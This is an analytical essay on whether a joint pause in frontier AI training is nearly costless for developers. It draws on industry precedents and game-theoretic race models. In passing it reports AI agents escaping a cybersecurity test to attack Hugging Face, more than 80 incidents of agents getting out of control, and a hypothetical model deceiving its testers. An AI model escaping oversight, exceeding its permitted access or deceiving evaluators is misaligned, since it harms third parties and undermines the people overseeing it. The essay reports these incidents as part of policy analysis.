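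Pass-through helps developers less with the cost of a pause. The Staples figures cover costs that rise with every item sold, such as the wholesale price of a pen. The cost of idle training hardware, including interest, is the same however much a developer sells, so it doesn't give the developer much reason to change its prices, at least in the short run. Prices could even fall during a joint pause if developers used their spare hardware to serve more customers.

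### Restraint in other industries

Congress banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio from January 1971, and the cigarette companies may have gained from this shared restraint. Six companies then controlled more than 99% of the market, according to *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (Doron, 1979). A Philip Morris executive said the main purpose of television advertising was "to switch people from one brand to another". If so, the companies' advertisements largely cancelled one another out, and the companies could all stop without losing many sales.

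The tobacco industry had some idea of this in advance. In 1968 the stockbroker Smith, Barney estimated that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by roughly 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at Lorillard and at Liggett and Myers. In 1969 the industry offered to withdraw its broadcast advertisements by September 1970 if Congress exempted it from antitrust law.

After the ban, the companies spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, but sources disagree about how long the saving lasted. Doron reports that spending stayed well below its 1964–71 average for another five years. Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, found that it passed its old level within five years. Qi's account is probably the better one because it draws on confidential company data released through later lawsuits. The companies had moved their spending to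 print, as Gallet (1999) describes in *The effect of the 1971 advertising ban on behavior*. The journal version of Qi's paper attributes 74% of the rebound to the dynamics of competition in the industry and 26% to learning.

Studies of share prices disagree on whether the companies gained overall. One early study found that the ban had raised their value, but Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, retested the claim and reached a conflicting result. Wooster and Gallet (2005) examined the daily share returns of five cigarette companies around 23 regulatory events and estimated that antismoking policies between 1964 and 1971 cost the industry about $1.5 billion. That figure covers all the policies, so the ban could have helped the companies while the others hurt them.

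Apart from saving the companies money, the ban helped them by ending broadcasters' obligation to give antismoking campaigners free airtime to balance the cigarette advertisements. That airtime had been worth about $50 million a year. Cigarette sales then grew by an average of 2.5% a year for five years. Some of the apparent gain from shared restraint may therefore have come from the campaigners' loss of airtime.

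AI training only partly resembles cigarette advertising. Some training spending merely keeps a developer level with its rivals, and it could save that money in a joint pause without losing customers. But training also produces models that do more for their users and attract new ones, which brand-switching advertisements did not. The cigarette companies' move of their savings into print advertising is a closer parallel. Developers that could not train larger models would probably compete harder on prices, products or smaller models, which would use up some of the savings from a pause.

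Evidence from advertising bans also suggests that a joint restriction can favour established companies over smaller ones. *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* (Mirza, 2019) used data on 64 countries from 2001 to 2017 to compare those that adopted their first ban in that period with the rest. It measured concentration on a scale that reaches 1 when a single company has the whole market. Bans raised concentration by about 0.06, from an average of 0.44. The increase was 0.08 in developing countries, and there was no effect in developed ones. Mirza attributes the increase to well-known brands being able to rely on their reputations while smaller ones lose the chance to build theirs. An AI pause could protect established developers in a similar way, although a short one would give them much less time to benefit.

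The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit production, so a company that cut back did not simply lose sales to foreign competitors. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it could expect to sell its customers substitutes. A developer in a joint pause can sell only its existing models, and its best substitute for a dangerous model may be the safer version it is using the pause to build.

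In both cases governments set the rules. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of companies promising restraint together with no punishment for those that fall short. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

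King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. In their main analysis, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that membership made companies worse, though they found no sign of improvement either. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, possibly because membership protected them from criticism.

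King and Lenox's results matter for the cost of a joint pause, although they did not measure what restraint cost the members. AI safety frameworks also leave developers to judge much of their own compliance. If a joint pause worked the same way, a developer that stopped might believe that m was 1 while several rivals secretly continued, and it would bear part of R as well as F. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance. A pause would involve far fewer companies than the 160 that belonged to Responsible Care by 1996, which should make cheating easier to notice. However, developers publish nothing about their training runs as detailed as the emissions records King and Lenox used.

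### Nearly costless for whom, and for how long

The phrase "nearly costless" is most accurate for a large developer with plenty of cash that joins a single short pause and keeps selling its existing models. Even then, the pause is nearly costless mainly in comparison with pausing alone.

The cost grows with the length of the pause. At the same 10% discount rate, a joint delay of one year reduces the value of future profits by about 9%, compared with 1.6% for two months. Repeated pauses add up. Suppose developers normally release a model every twelve months, and pacing stretches the gap to fourteen. The second model is two months late, the third four months, and the seventh a full year. If each model earns the same total profit as before, the value of the whole series falls by about 14%. Extra sales during the added months would recover some of this, but a permanent slowdown still costs much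 more than one two-month pause.

Even a short joint pause is more likely to hurt small developers, companies with expensive debt, and customers waiting for better models. Developers in this position may refuse to join, or may ask for exemptions or financial help first. If enough of them stay out and keep training models, the developers that do pause will again be at a competitive disadvantage.

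## The case that pausing alone costs less than developers say

Some critics think R, the competitive cost of pausing alone, is smaller than developers suggest, while others think a lone pause brings savings that offset it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". Grace compares developers to cities rushing to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. By racing, developers show that they think speed benefits them, but they could be wrong.

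### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead for safety work and still finish first. For example, a two-month pause would cut a six-month lead to four months. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) includes a plan in which the leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on making its models behave as intended.

How much the company loses by giving up those two months depends on why its lead is valuable. If only first place matters, it loses almost nothing until its lead is nearly gone. If customers pay more for every month of advantage, it loses about a third of the lead's value. The lead may also shrink by less than two months, because followers learn partly by copying the leader and would have less to copy.

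A developer's lead may not last long even without a pause. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises governments that drop safety rules to get ahead, and argues that doing so does not give them a lasting technological lead. If that is also true of companies, a developer that pauses gives up an advantage that would soon have shrunk anyway, and has a fair chance of catching up if it falls behind.

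The best reply is that a month's lead becomes more valuable as AI speeds up AI research. Suppose models' usefulness doubles every year. A developer two months behind then has a model 89% as useful as the leader's. If usefulness doubles every four months, the figure is 71%. A developer also has to guess how far ahead it is, since it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models.

A pause that does a developer little harm may also be too short to achieve much. Greenblatt's more cautious plans allow one to three years of safety work with the US government's help, or ten years with strong international cooperation. A developer with a nine-month lead could not pause for that long and stay ahead.

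### Avoiding an accident

A pause can save a developer money if it prevents an accident. If the pause lowers the probability of an accident by q, and the accident would cost the developer H, the earlier formula becomes:

**cost = F + R(1 − m) − qH**

In the earlier example, F was 10 and R was 90, so pausing alone cost 100. Suppose the pause also makes an accident costing 400 ten percentage points less likely. This saves an expected 40, so pausing alone now costs 60, and a joint pause would leave the developer 30 better off. Avoiding accidents therefore lowers the cost of pausing alone, but rivals' conduct matters just as much because R is still 90.

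California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what H might include. The state sued in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

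California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants restitution and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations by each defendant would cost $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but a million by each would cost $5 billion.

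OpenAI had other trouble before the lawsuit. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the break-in, and Alabama issued a subpoena in August. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The company had to slow model development anyway, so it suffered both an accident and a slowdown. In a post that Nolan quotes, Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

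An earlier pause in training might not have prevented the break-in, though. The agents escaped during a cybersecurity test, and the lawsuit is mainly about weak safeguards and monitoring, which OpenAI could have improved while training continued. The break-in is stronger evidence for adding safeguards early than for pausing, unless they could not have been ready in time.

The court has also not yet ruled. OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Even if California wins, developers may not become more careful. Part of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public, so a developer could lower its legal risk by promising less.

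### Winning customers and staff

A reputation for care might attract customers to replace some of those a developer loses during a pause. Anthropic's growth seems to support this. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that 34.4% of businesses using Ramp, an expense-management company, paid for Anthropic's products in April 2026, against 32.3% for OpenAI's, which put Anthropic ahead for the first time. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that by August Anthropic's share had reached 43.8% and its lead had widened.

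The timing does not suggest that customers were rewarding safety. Anthropic took the lead three months before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Its share rose about nine points between April and July, but only a third of a point in August, the first full month after the news. Anthropic had also just reported incidents involving its own models, so cautious buyers had no obvious reason to prefer it.

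Surveys of business buyers also give this case little support. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* asked companies why they had changed their AI systems in the past year. Among the largest companies, 48% named security, privacy or data governance as a major reason, and only 22% named lower cost. But these buyers were probably thinking of their own data, which a developer can protect without pausing. Model quality was a major reason for 49%, and a pause could make a developer's models worse than its rivals'.

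Customers can also leave quickly. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between Anthropic's coding model and OpenAI's as minimal. A good reputation may not hold customers for long once a rival has a better model. But low switching costs also make it easier for a developer to win customers back after a pause, so its losses may be temporary.

Supporters of a lone pause sometimes cite Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which appears to have helped the company's reputation more than it hurt sales. The comparison is weak because Anthropic could keep improving its products during that dispute. Responsible practices may also attract recruits, but researchers who want to work on the newest models might leave a company that had stopped training them.

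None of this evidence isolates how customers or staff respond to a pause. It is too weak to justify subtracting much from R, but it also does not show that customers punish developers for restraint.

### Setting an example

A public pause may persuade rivals to slow down, which would raise m. If a developer stops because its model deceived the people testing it, and publishes the evidence, rivals with similar models have a reason to look for the same fault. Their employees can also cite the pause when arguing for one at their own company. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model in which a company can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower.

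The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about two weeks apart could be an example of companies reacting to each other. But Anthropic paused after incidents involving its own models, so both companies may have been reacting to similar accidents instead. Some people in the industry credited the employees' petition.

This argument also conflicts with the idea of using up a lead. A pause that costs the leader almost nothing is weak evidence that the leader is worried, so rivals have less reason to copy it. A costly pause is stronger evidence, but the leader loses more if nobody follows.

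A developer can limit the loss by announcing a two-week pause and offering to extend it to two months if rivals join. If R builds up evenly over the two months, the developer loses only about a quarter of R if they refuse. It may not be able to repeat the offer many times, since each failure makes the next pause less persuasive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

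### Pausing from behind

Another argument applies to a developer that is losing the race. The leader may be rushing mainly because it fears being overtaken by the developer behind it. If the follower visibly stops, the leader can spend more time on safety. The follower gives up little, because it was going to lose anyway, and it is more likely to survive the leader's victory.

The follower does not need to be sure that the leader will respond. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the leader slows down, and that slowing down would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%. By pausing, the follower lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points on average. That is worth having if the pause costs it nothing, which requires several conditions:

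- The follower has no realistic chance of overtaking the leader, either at their current speeds or because the leader slows down by itself.
- The follower would rather see the leader win safely than risk a catastrophe.
- Second place is worth almost nothing.

To respond, the leader must be able to tell whether the follower has resumed training, and it must be confident that the follower could not then catch up, even after an unexpected breakthrough. It must also expect a few months of extra work to make its own model noticeably safer.

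The condition about second place is false in today's market. In April, almost a third of Ramp's customers were paying OpenAI, which ranked second among them. The condition could hold in a race to build an AI so powerful that whoever has it first controls everything afterwards, but a follower would need to be very sure it was in such a race before giving up its business.

Extra competitors weaken the argument further. If the second developer is five months behind the leader and the third is six months behind, a pause by the second gives the leader only one more month. Both would have to pause to give the leader much more time.

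Together with the argument about using up a lead, this suggests that R is smallest for a developer that is far ahead or too far behind to catch up. It is largest for developers that are close together, because a short pause can change their order. A developer that says it would lose too much by pausing should therefore be able to say roughly where it stands relative to its competitors.

### Reason or excuse

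Many people suspect that developers use "our rivals would not stop" as a convenient excuse. When employees of the leading companies petitioned the US government in July, the most common criticism was "You could just stop", according to The AI Daily Brief. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, parodied the petition as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". The criticism is a little unfair to most of the signatories, who cannot stop their companies by resigning.

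Governments use the same argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An essay on the legal-affairs site Lawfare describes how politicians and lobbyists cited the race with China to support a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Grace objects that people who invoke a race often use it to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on persuading their competitors to slow down. Without trying to persuade them, they can't find out whether those competitors would have agreed.

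A developer's reason is more likely to be genuine if the developer has tried to get its rivals to match it. Anthropic wrote in June that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too, as Lawfare reports. This is more than most companies have offered, but Anthropic stated an expectation rather than a promise, and the offer committed it to little while no system existed for verifying a pause. Funding the development of such a system, or letting rivals' inspectors in first, would be better evidence. The petition is even weaker evidence. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one later.

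A developer can also name in advance the conditions under which it would pause. Anthropic's policy does this for two situations, so outsiders can at least argue about whether they have arisen. It is much harder to hold Anthropic to its statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations. The most convincing condition would be one that rivals could meet right away, such as "we will stop for two months if these three companies do", because there is a real chance that they would accept and the developer would then have to pause.

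Rivals' conduct is a poor excuse for skipping precautions that do little to weaken a developer's competitive position. California says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Fear of frightening customers might explain some of that gap, but OpenAI could have disclosed the rest without stopping any training.

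Even a developer that does all of this could be wrong about R. It may sincerely believe that a lone pause would ruin it when the loss would actually be small. A developer that only wants an excuse may also happen to be right about what its rivals would do.

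## What formal models of the race say

A developer loses less by pausing if its rival also pauses, but it may still prefer to race. In the assurance game described earlier, A should pause if it thinks the probability p that B will pause is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, pausing gives A an average payoff of 3p and racing gives 2p + 2. Pausing would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

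In the prisoner's dilemma, A still benefits a lot from B's pause. If both race, each gets 2. Compared with that, pausing leaves A 2 worse off if B races and 1 better off if B also pauses. A still races even if B pauses, because B's pause also raises A's payoff from racing from 2 to 4.

The cost formula leaves out this temptation. It compares a pause with a world in which everyone races, whereas a developer whose rivals have stopped has to compare it with racing alone. Let S be what a pause is worth to the developer in extra safety, and G what the developer would gain by carrying on while all its rivals paused. It should pause if

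**S > F + R(1 − m) + Gm**

In the earlier example, F was 10 and R was 90. If the gain from getting ahead equals the loss from falling behind, G is also 90, and the right-hand side is 100 whatever m is. With G at 90, a pause matched by all rivals reduces the developer's loss from pausing from 100 to 10 but doesn't change its decision. If G is only 20, the developer needs S to be above 100 to pause alone, but only above 30 to join a pause by all its rivals. So a rival's restraint changes the best choice when the loss from falling behind is larger than the gain from getting ahead. That is probably more true of a comfortable leader than of a follower hoping to overtake.

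### How likely a catastrophe has to be

A rival's pause can also make a developer's own pause more useful. The rule above ignores this because it treats S as fixed. Suppose two developers are deciding whether to build an AI so powerful that the first one finished determines the future. The winner's payoff is W and the loser's is −W. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability d, and a catastrophe lowers both payoffs by C. If neither builds, both get 0.

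A developer that builds alone expects a payoff of (1 − d)W − dC, which is positive if d is below W/(W + C). In that case each developer should build regardless of what the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If d is above that threshold, the game is an assurance game, in which neither wants to build alone but each still wants to build if the other does. Once the other is building, the danger is the same whoever wins, and each would rather be the winner.

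If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes when d reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the game changes at 1%. Just above this threshold, though, a developer has to be almost certain that its rival will pause. With the nine-to-one ratio, it needs to be 63% sure when d is 15% and 44% sure when d is 20%. The harm from losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a developer can't lose to a rival that has paused, but it does affect how sure the developer needs to be. If losing did it no harm, 29% would be enough when d is 20%.

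All this assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. A developer that joins the race then adds no danger, because its rival would have taken the same risk anyway. If the loser's AI is instead half as likely as the winner's to cause a catastrophe, and the nine-to-one ratio stays the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 10%, and an assurance game from there to about 22%. Above 22%, each developer should pause whatever its rival does, though the rival's conduct still affects how well it does.

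*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and gives this as another reason to reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model. If racing has this effect, p depends partly on the developer's own choice, and a developer that races because it expects its opponents to race may make them more likely to do so.

Developers' public statements do not settle which game they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that outcome. Amodei's answer fits either game, since developers prefer a joint pause to a joint race in both. Hassabis's answer is better evidence for an assurance game because the question assumed that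 everyone else would stop, although advocating a pause is easier than keeping to one while rivals are also pausing.

### Races among several developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the model mentioned earlier, in which a company can gain by committing to go slower. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. A catastrophe harms every company, whichever one causes it. As more companies enter the race, each moves resources from safety to speed.

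If one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and they may all end up better off. This supports the view that developers overstate R, since a company loses less ground by pausing if its rivals also slow down than if they ignore the pause. But the commitment has to be credible, because a company that could quietly speed up again after its rivals had slowed would have a reason to do so, and its rivals should expect this.

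In another result, which the University of Chicago describes as more surprising, companies may keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Suppose a safe victory is worth 50 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to everyone, and the winner's AI has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −10 on average. But a company that stays out while a rival builds AGI expects −40, because it suffers any catastrophe and has no chance of winning. Joining with an even chance of winning raises its expected value to −25, so it joins.

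If the rival stopped, the company would stop too, because building alone is worth −10 and stopping is worth 0. In this example a match changes the decision, as the first view requires. In the paper, AGI has negative expected value only when the number of companies is above a critical number. Below it, AGI is worth having, and a company whose rivals had stopped might well keep building. A company left alone could also afford to spend more on safety, which might make building worthwhile again.

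Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race among three developers, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing to devote to research. Arriving early improves its chance of a large commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

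In Gan's model, three racing developers spend half their computing on research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A binding common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the incentives rather than forecast the outcome. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%.

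The gap arises because racing developers need a much larger safety gain to justify a month's delay. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard, a measure of total risk, by 0.0025. A racing developer needs a reduction of 0.083, which is 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, 0.0025 comes from impatience for profits, 0.005 from each developer counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 from competition for the prize.

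Gan's assumptions also imply values for F, R and G. A developer level with its two rivals has a one in three chance of winning the prize. If it alone arrives two months late, its chance falls to about 30%, and it loses about 5% of what it expects to earn if there is no catastrophe (R). It loses another 0.5% by waiting longer for its profits, as it would in a joint delay (F). R is therefore about ten times F, as the first view holds. If both rivals arrive two months late and the developer doesn't, it gains about 5% (G). The delay is much cheaper for the developer if its rivals match it, but because G is almost equal to R, the developer has hardly any more reason to accept it.

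This explains why one developer's restraint achieves so little in the model. When one of the three cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. If all three voluntarily adopted the common rule, each would gain by speeding up again.

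Gan is also less confident than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will slow down when one developer slows slightly. With two developers, the rival does slow. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is more than three times what each developer keeps without winning it, and with five, only if it is more than fifteen times as large. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. Setting an example may therefore work better in a race between two developers than in one with more.

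These results cannot test the claim that a joint pause is expensive. Gan's model leaves out revenue from customers during the race, and its only cost for a joint delay is a longer wait for the final profits. Including idle hardware and lost sales would make F larger.

### Close rivals and what they know

A leading developer can take more precautions without losing the race when its nearest competitor is further behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that differ in ability. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level.

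If every team knows every other team's ability, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 then chooses a safety level of 0.3, because any more would let the second team win. If the second team fell back by another 0.2, the leader would raise its safety level to 0.5. In this model, a rival's restraint changes the leader's choice even without an agreement. This supports the arguments for using a lead to improve safety and for pausing when behind, but it also means that teams with nearly equal ability take almost no precautions.

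The race is usually more dangerous when there are more teams, and when teams know more about the teams' abilities. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for an example where abilities vary by up to 2 and each team again considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
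| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own ability nor its rivals' has to choose a level of safety suited to an average race. When teams know only their own abilities, weak ones take more risks to compensate. When they know everyone's abilities, closely matched teams can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

The warning about shared information seems to apply mainly to races in which a small lead is very likely to decide the winner. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* re-examined the result and found that less decisive races are safer when developers know everyone's ability than when each knows only its own. Some developers learn that they are far apart and compete less, which reduces the danger by more than others increase it when they learn they are close. AI developers whose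 customers can switch between them are probably closer to this case than to a race with a single winner.

The same work found that a race is more dangerous when the loser has more influence on overall safety. Every developer in this model is in the race and chooses only how careful to be, and each gets less benefit from its own care if safety depends partly on others. In the earlier game, a developer could avoid adding danger by staying out, so a dangerous loser gave both developers a reason to pause.

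A leader that pauses may also be caught in less time than its nominal lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually loses that source of progress and needs 12 months to catch up. But if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. The longer figure supports the view that a leader can pause without losing much, but the shorter one is probably closer for developers with similar resources.

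### Agreements with penalties

Binding agreements can change developers' choices by penalising those that race after promising not to. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues tested such agreements in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), using a model that builds on *To regulate or not* (2019). Two developers work through the many steps needed to dominate a market. Safe development costs more and is slower; in the main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish takes a large prize, but a developer that cuts corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. Developers tend to copy strategies that have done well.

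At that speed, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster:

- **Below about 33%**, the developers do best as a group when both cut corners, because they finish sooner.
- **Between 33% and 78%**, they would do better as a group by being safe, but imitation leads them to cut corners.
- **Above 78%**, safe development spreads by itself.

The payoffs in the middle range form a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67% and an assurance game above that. Even in the assurance game, being safe is the better choice for a developer only if its rival is more than 50% likely to be safe too, so safety does not spread without help.

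Han and colleagues then let two developers promise in advance to be safe. The promise is binding only if both make it. Either the other developer or an outside institution can punish a developer that breaks it by slowing it down, for example from 1.5 times the safe speed to half the safe speed. A developer that refuses to make the promise can cut corners without punishment.

In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy was a conditional commitment. The developer signs the agreement, keeps its word if the other developer signs too, races if the other doesn't, and punishes cheats. Agreements reduced unsafe development most clearly in this range when punishment was otherwise weak. Punishing all unsafe development slowed developers even when the risk was low enough for speed to benefit them, and agreements avoided this problem. But if punishing a cheat slowed the punisher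 as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated anyway.

The results support the first view in the middle range, where developers want to be safe together but not alone. At low risk they support the second, because developers lose more than they gain from restraint even when they all practise it. However, a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. If it also harmed rivals and the public, the case for letting developers opt out would be weaker. AI developers also have no obvious way to slow a cheating rival themselves, so the penalty would probably have to come from a government or a supplier.

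### Repeated decisions

Developers can also punish one another by going back to racing. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma every few months, and each promises to pause until the other races, then to race for good. If A breaks the pause, it gains 1 point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). Keeping the pause is worthwhile if A values each round at least 50% as much as the one before. If B takes an extra round to notice, the threshold rises to about 71%.

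Repetition therefore makes a joint pause possible in a prisoner's dilemma, which no value of p could do in a single round. But two developers that expect each other to race will still race. The threat of retaliation also fails if breaking the pause is likely to end the contest. If A's extra progress has a 60% chance of giving it a permanent victory, B's later retaliation matters to A only 40% of the time.

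*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it can happen only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing is twice as fast as pacing. If both companies pace, they give up profit growth at a rate of 0.5. A company that paces while the other races gives up growth at a rate of 1. In the cost formula, F and R are both 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh compare these figures with the effective hazard, a constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as unattractive as the actual, changing risk does.

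If the effective hazard is below 0.5, companies that start level with safety cannot sustain joint pacing, because they lose more from it than they gain. Between 0.5 and 1, both joint pacing and joint racing are stable. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by pacing for a while even against a rival that never slowed. These ranges roughly match the three views in the debate: at low risk even joint restraint isn't worthwhile, at medium risk restraint is worthwhile only if rivals also hold back, and at high risk a company should hold back even alone. People who disagree about how much a company would lose by pausing may therefore be disagreeing about the level of danger.

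In the medium range, too, a small loss can be enough to prevent restraint. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a company with a slight lead earns 0.3396 per unit of current profit if it slows until its rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races throughout. It therefore prefers to race, even though slowing alone would cost it only about 1.5%. From a level start, joint pacing would be worth 0.4, which is 16% more than joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a permanent race can sustain joint pacing throughout this range, provided that each company soon learns if the other has sped up.

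In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that can never restart once they stop. Suppose the technology is already so dangerous that neither company would advance further if the other stood still. If one stops and the other sees it immediately, the other stops too. The first company to stop therefore loses little, which supports the third view. But if the rival learns of the stop slowly, the company that stopped falls behind while the other keeps adding to the danger, and both may race forever.

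In a version of the model where a company suspects that its rival may never stop, the outcome also depends on trust. With low trust, the companies always race forever, and with medium trust they may either race forever or stop. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news doesn't always help at medium trust, because it can lead each company to wait for the other to stop first. Unlike a company that stops in the model, a real developer can resume training a few weeks after pausing, so its rival has less reason to treat a pause as proof that the danger has ended.

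*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This is evidence against relying on a follower to pause so that the leader can be careful, although the participants were not running companies.

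### The timing of a release

A developer that has finished a model can choose to release it to some people before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab whose AI can help both defenders and attackers of computer systems. The defenders may be no better off if both groups get the AI at once, but they can use a head start to protect themselves. The lab's best delay balances this benefit against what it loses by postponing the general release.

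The model covers only one lab's decision, but we can infer from it how a rival could change that decision. If a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone halfway through the delay, attackers no longer have to wait. The lab keeps losing sales while the defenders' advantage shrinks, so it has less reason to continue the delay. If the rival also delays, defenders keep their advantage and the lab loses fewer sales. Whether rivals match the lab may therefore matter more for a decision to withhold a model than for a decision to pause training, at least when the danger comes from misuse.

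### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models assume about the prize, the harm and the number of decisions.

| Model | Prize | Who a disaster harms | Decisions | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Winner takes all | Every team | One choice of safety level | First for close rivals, third for a clear leader |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Very large for the first to finish | Every company | One division of resources | First, with some support for the third if a commitment is credible |
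| Gan, on three developers | Large prize, plus something for every survivor | Every developer | One lasting choice of speed | First |
| Han and colleagues | Large prize for the first to finish | Only the developer that cuts corners | One strategy for many rounds | Second at low risk, first at medium risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Shared market | Both companies | Continuous | Second, first or third as risk rises |
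| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Shared market | Both companies | One permanent stop each | Third, if rivals notice quickly |

The prize has a large effect even within a single model. When Gan makes the race half as sensitive to an early arrival, developers cut research from 50% of their computing to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. When Gan makes it twice as sensitive, they put all their computing into research except a fixed 5% for safety, and the chance rises to 81%. A developer that justifies its speed by citing a winner-takes-all race is therefore relying on one of the argument's most important assumptions, and today's market does not look like such a race.

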